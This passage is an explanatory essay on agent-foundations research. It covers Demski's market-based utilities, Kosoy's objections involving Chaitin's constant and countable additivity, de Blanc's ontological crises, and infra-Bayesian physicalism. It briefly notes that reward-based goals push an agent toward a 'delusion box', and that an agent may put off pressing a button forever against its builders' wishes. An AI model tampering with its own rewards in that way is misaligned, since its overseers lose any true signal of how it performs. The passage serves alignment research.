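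One reader understood how a market could settle on a probability, because traders can be right or wrong about a fact, but asked how it could settle on a utility. Demski described two possibilities. If the agent receives rewards, each reward can pay a dividend to whoever holds shares in utility, so traders who predict rewards well get richer. If the agent receives no feedback, the shares are like collector's items, worth only what other traders will pay. The market still pushes the prices towards coherence. For example, if the agent thinks rain and no rain are equally likely, and values its situation at 4 given rain and 8 given no rain, a trader can profit unless the agent's overall estimate of that value is close to 6.

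Traders can also bet on how good things will be if the agent pulls a certain lever. In the basic version, the market settles these bets only if the agent pulls it. This raises the same problem as the trader who bet against the ten-dollar bill and never lost, because the agent kept taking the five. Demski hoped that people could judge the actions the agent did not take.

An agent of this kind may also put off pressing a button forever if waiting brings some benefit each day. Logical induction does not guarantee correct beliefs about whether an endless process will stop, so the agent can keep believing that it will press the button later. Demski compares this belief, which is consistent but wrong, to believing in nonstandard numbers. He thinks the people who built such a system might object strongly, and he regards how to correct it as a problem for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI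 systems do what people want.

### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, gave the most detailed criticism in a review of the post. She agrees that it is a mistake to define preferences over the details of physics, but finds the case for the Jeffrey-Bolker framework weak.

Her main technical objection is that estimates of value can be as hard to compute as the utility function they replace. Suppose someone writes a random program at the start by tossing a coin for each digit, and the agent presses the button on day $n$ exactly when the program halts after $n$ steps. We can calculate the probability of a press by any given day, because a program that halts within $n$ steps can have read at most $n$ digits, which leaves finitely many cases to run. The probability that the agent *ever* presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's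 constant, Ω. No program can calculate Ω to arbitrary accuracy. The desirability of the agent's situation is $10\,\Omega - 10\,(1 - \Omega) = 20\,\Omega - 10$, so no program can calculate that to arbitrary accuracy either.

Demski's table avoided this difficulty only because its probabilities had a convenient sum. Elsewhere in the discussion he mentions a possible way out, dropping *countable additivity*, the rule that if infinitely many propositions exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Demski says an agent cannot enforce this rule on its beliefs by checking finitely many of them. But Joyce's statement of Jeffrey's theory includes countable additivity, so Demski would need a looser version of the theory.

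Without the rule, the agent can use a figure it can compute, but the figure may be badly wrong. Suppose its probabilities for each day add up to 0.8, and the agent, unable to calculate this, puts the chance of ever pressing at 0.9. No finite number of days will reveal a contradiction. After a very long wait with no press, it will have ruled out the days that held almost all of the 0.8. It will then think there is about a 0.1 / 0.2 = 50% chance of a press still to come, although it has almost no probability left for any particular day. It would be making the same mistake as the proof-based agents, which were sure that a press would eventually come when it never did.

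Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the computable ones thoroughly first. Discontinuous functions can also leave the agent with no best policy. For example, if pressing a button on day $t$ is worth $10 - 1/t$ and never pressing it is worth −10, then waiting one more day to press is always better, but an agent that keeps waiting never presses and gets −10, the worst result.

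Some readers thought uncomputable preferences were ordinary. One imagined a computer that runs an arbitrary program and pays its owner if the program ever halts. The owner could reasonably want the program to halt, even though no general method can determine whether it will. Another reader replied that the money would do her no good if she died first, which suggests that she values being paid within her lifetime, and a program can check for that. This reply handles the money example, but it doesn't cover a preference for a civilisation to last forever.

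Demski allows discontinuous preferences mainly because he does not want to rule out any that people might really have. Where no best policy exists, he would settle for limiting how much the agent loses through its mistakes, as logical induction does for beliefs. He later admitted that he had set up a "false dichotomy" by combining three separate points: that beliefs can attach directly to propositions, that values can too, and that uncomputable utilities then look less strange. One could accept the first two and still require utility to be computable.

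Kosoy's remaining objection is harder to answer. The framework does not specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, or how observations should change the desirability of those propositions. No one has proved that agents of this kind do well, either. Demski hoped that logical induction would fill these gaps, but in Kosoy's view he had not shown that it could.

### Carrying a goal over to a new model

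A goal stated in terms of an agent's concepts can become unclear when those concepts change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, and the goal would then have no clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of states and things that a model contains.

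AIXI avoids such crises because its goal concerns only the rewards it receives, and these mean the same whatever model it adopts. But a goal about rewards also leads an agent to use the delusion box. De Blanc wants the agent to care about changes in the world, so he looks for a systematic way to translate its utility function.

He considers models with finitely many hidden states. Each action moves the world between states with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. The translation is a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

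To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, φ from new to old and $\phi^{-1}$ from old to new, that make each model a good simulation of the other. (The second need not be a true inverse.) Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ describe the effect of action $x$ in the old and new models, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ describe what the agent observes in each state. He wants

$$\phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_0\, \phi \approx A_1$$

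and the same with the models exchanged. In other words, the agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the answer back with little error. De Blanc measures the errors using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the maps that make their sum smallest.

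In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of the search was roughly:

| New position | Old position it maps to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
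| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The method gives the right end of the new corridor a utility of 1 and every other position 0, as we would hope. In a less obvious case, where the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, it would now value position 4 at 1 and position 3 at about one half.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The search can also get stuck at a local solution, and it found several different ones even in this tiny example. Requiring φ to depend only on the structure of the two models creates another problem. Suppose an agent values a genuine painting and not a perfect copy, and its old model treats the two symmetrically in every other respect. A map that swaps them predicts everything equally well, so the method cannot determine which one the agent should value in the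 new model.

### Everyday concepts and learned physics

Kosoy would avoid translating the utility function by keeping it in the concepts in which it was first defined. Someone who cares about people has a rough model of what a person is, and her utility function can permanently be defined in terms of that model. When she learns physics, she gets a more detailed account of how people and other familiar things behave. It may add a great many states, but it refines the old model without replacing it, so her utility function never has to include quarks.

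At the start, such an agent has no view about the microscopic details, not even a probability for each possibility. Demski worried that it would be afraid of every novel experiment, since for all it knew, any unusual arrangement of particles might destroy the world. He accepted Kosoy's explanation that the agent's initial beliefs also include many specific refinements, so it can learn which arrangements are harmless.

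Demski and Kosoy continued to disagree about whether a person's values fit into a single set of concepts. Demski thinks people move between several. Someone might see some sense in the values of both a free-market economist and a hippie, and have to work out how they fit together even though they are mostly about different things. He sees no reason to assume that this process ever ends in a utility function over a definite set of entities. Kosoy replied that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time. She thinks an AI system should learn how they change, and that we should not expect the mathematics of rational agents to explain these changes.

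She has also developed a more ambitious theory, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set. In the physicalist version, the agent has beliefs about both the physical universe and the results of computations, and its utility function depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output. If a person's thinking is a computation, it is the same computation whether we describe their brain in terms of atoms or quantum fields, so the agent can keep its goal when its theory of physics changes.

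Kosoy cites the theory as evidence that an agent can have a utility function and still cope with new concepts. She acknowledges drawbacks, chiefly the *monotonicity principle*, which forbids a utility function from rating a universe as worse because it runs an additional computation. An agent that obeys this principle can want more happy minds to exist, but it cannot share most people's preference for a universe without a particular suffering mind over an otherwise identical universe that contains it.
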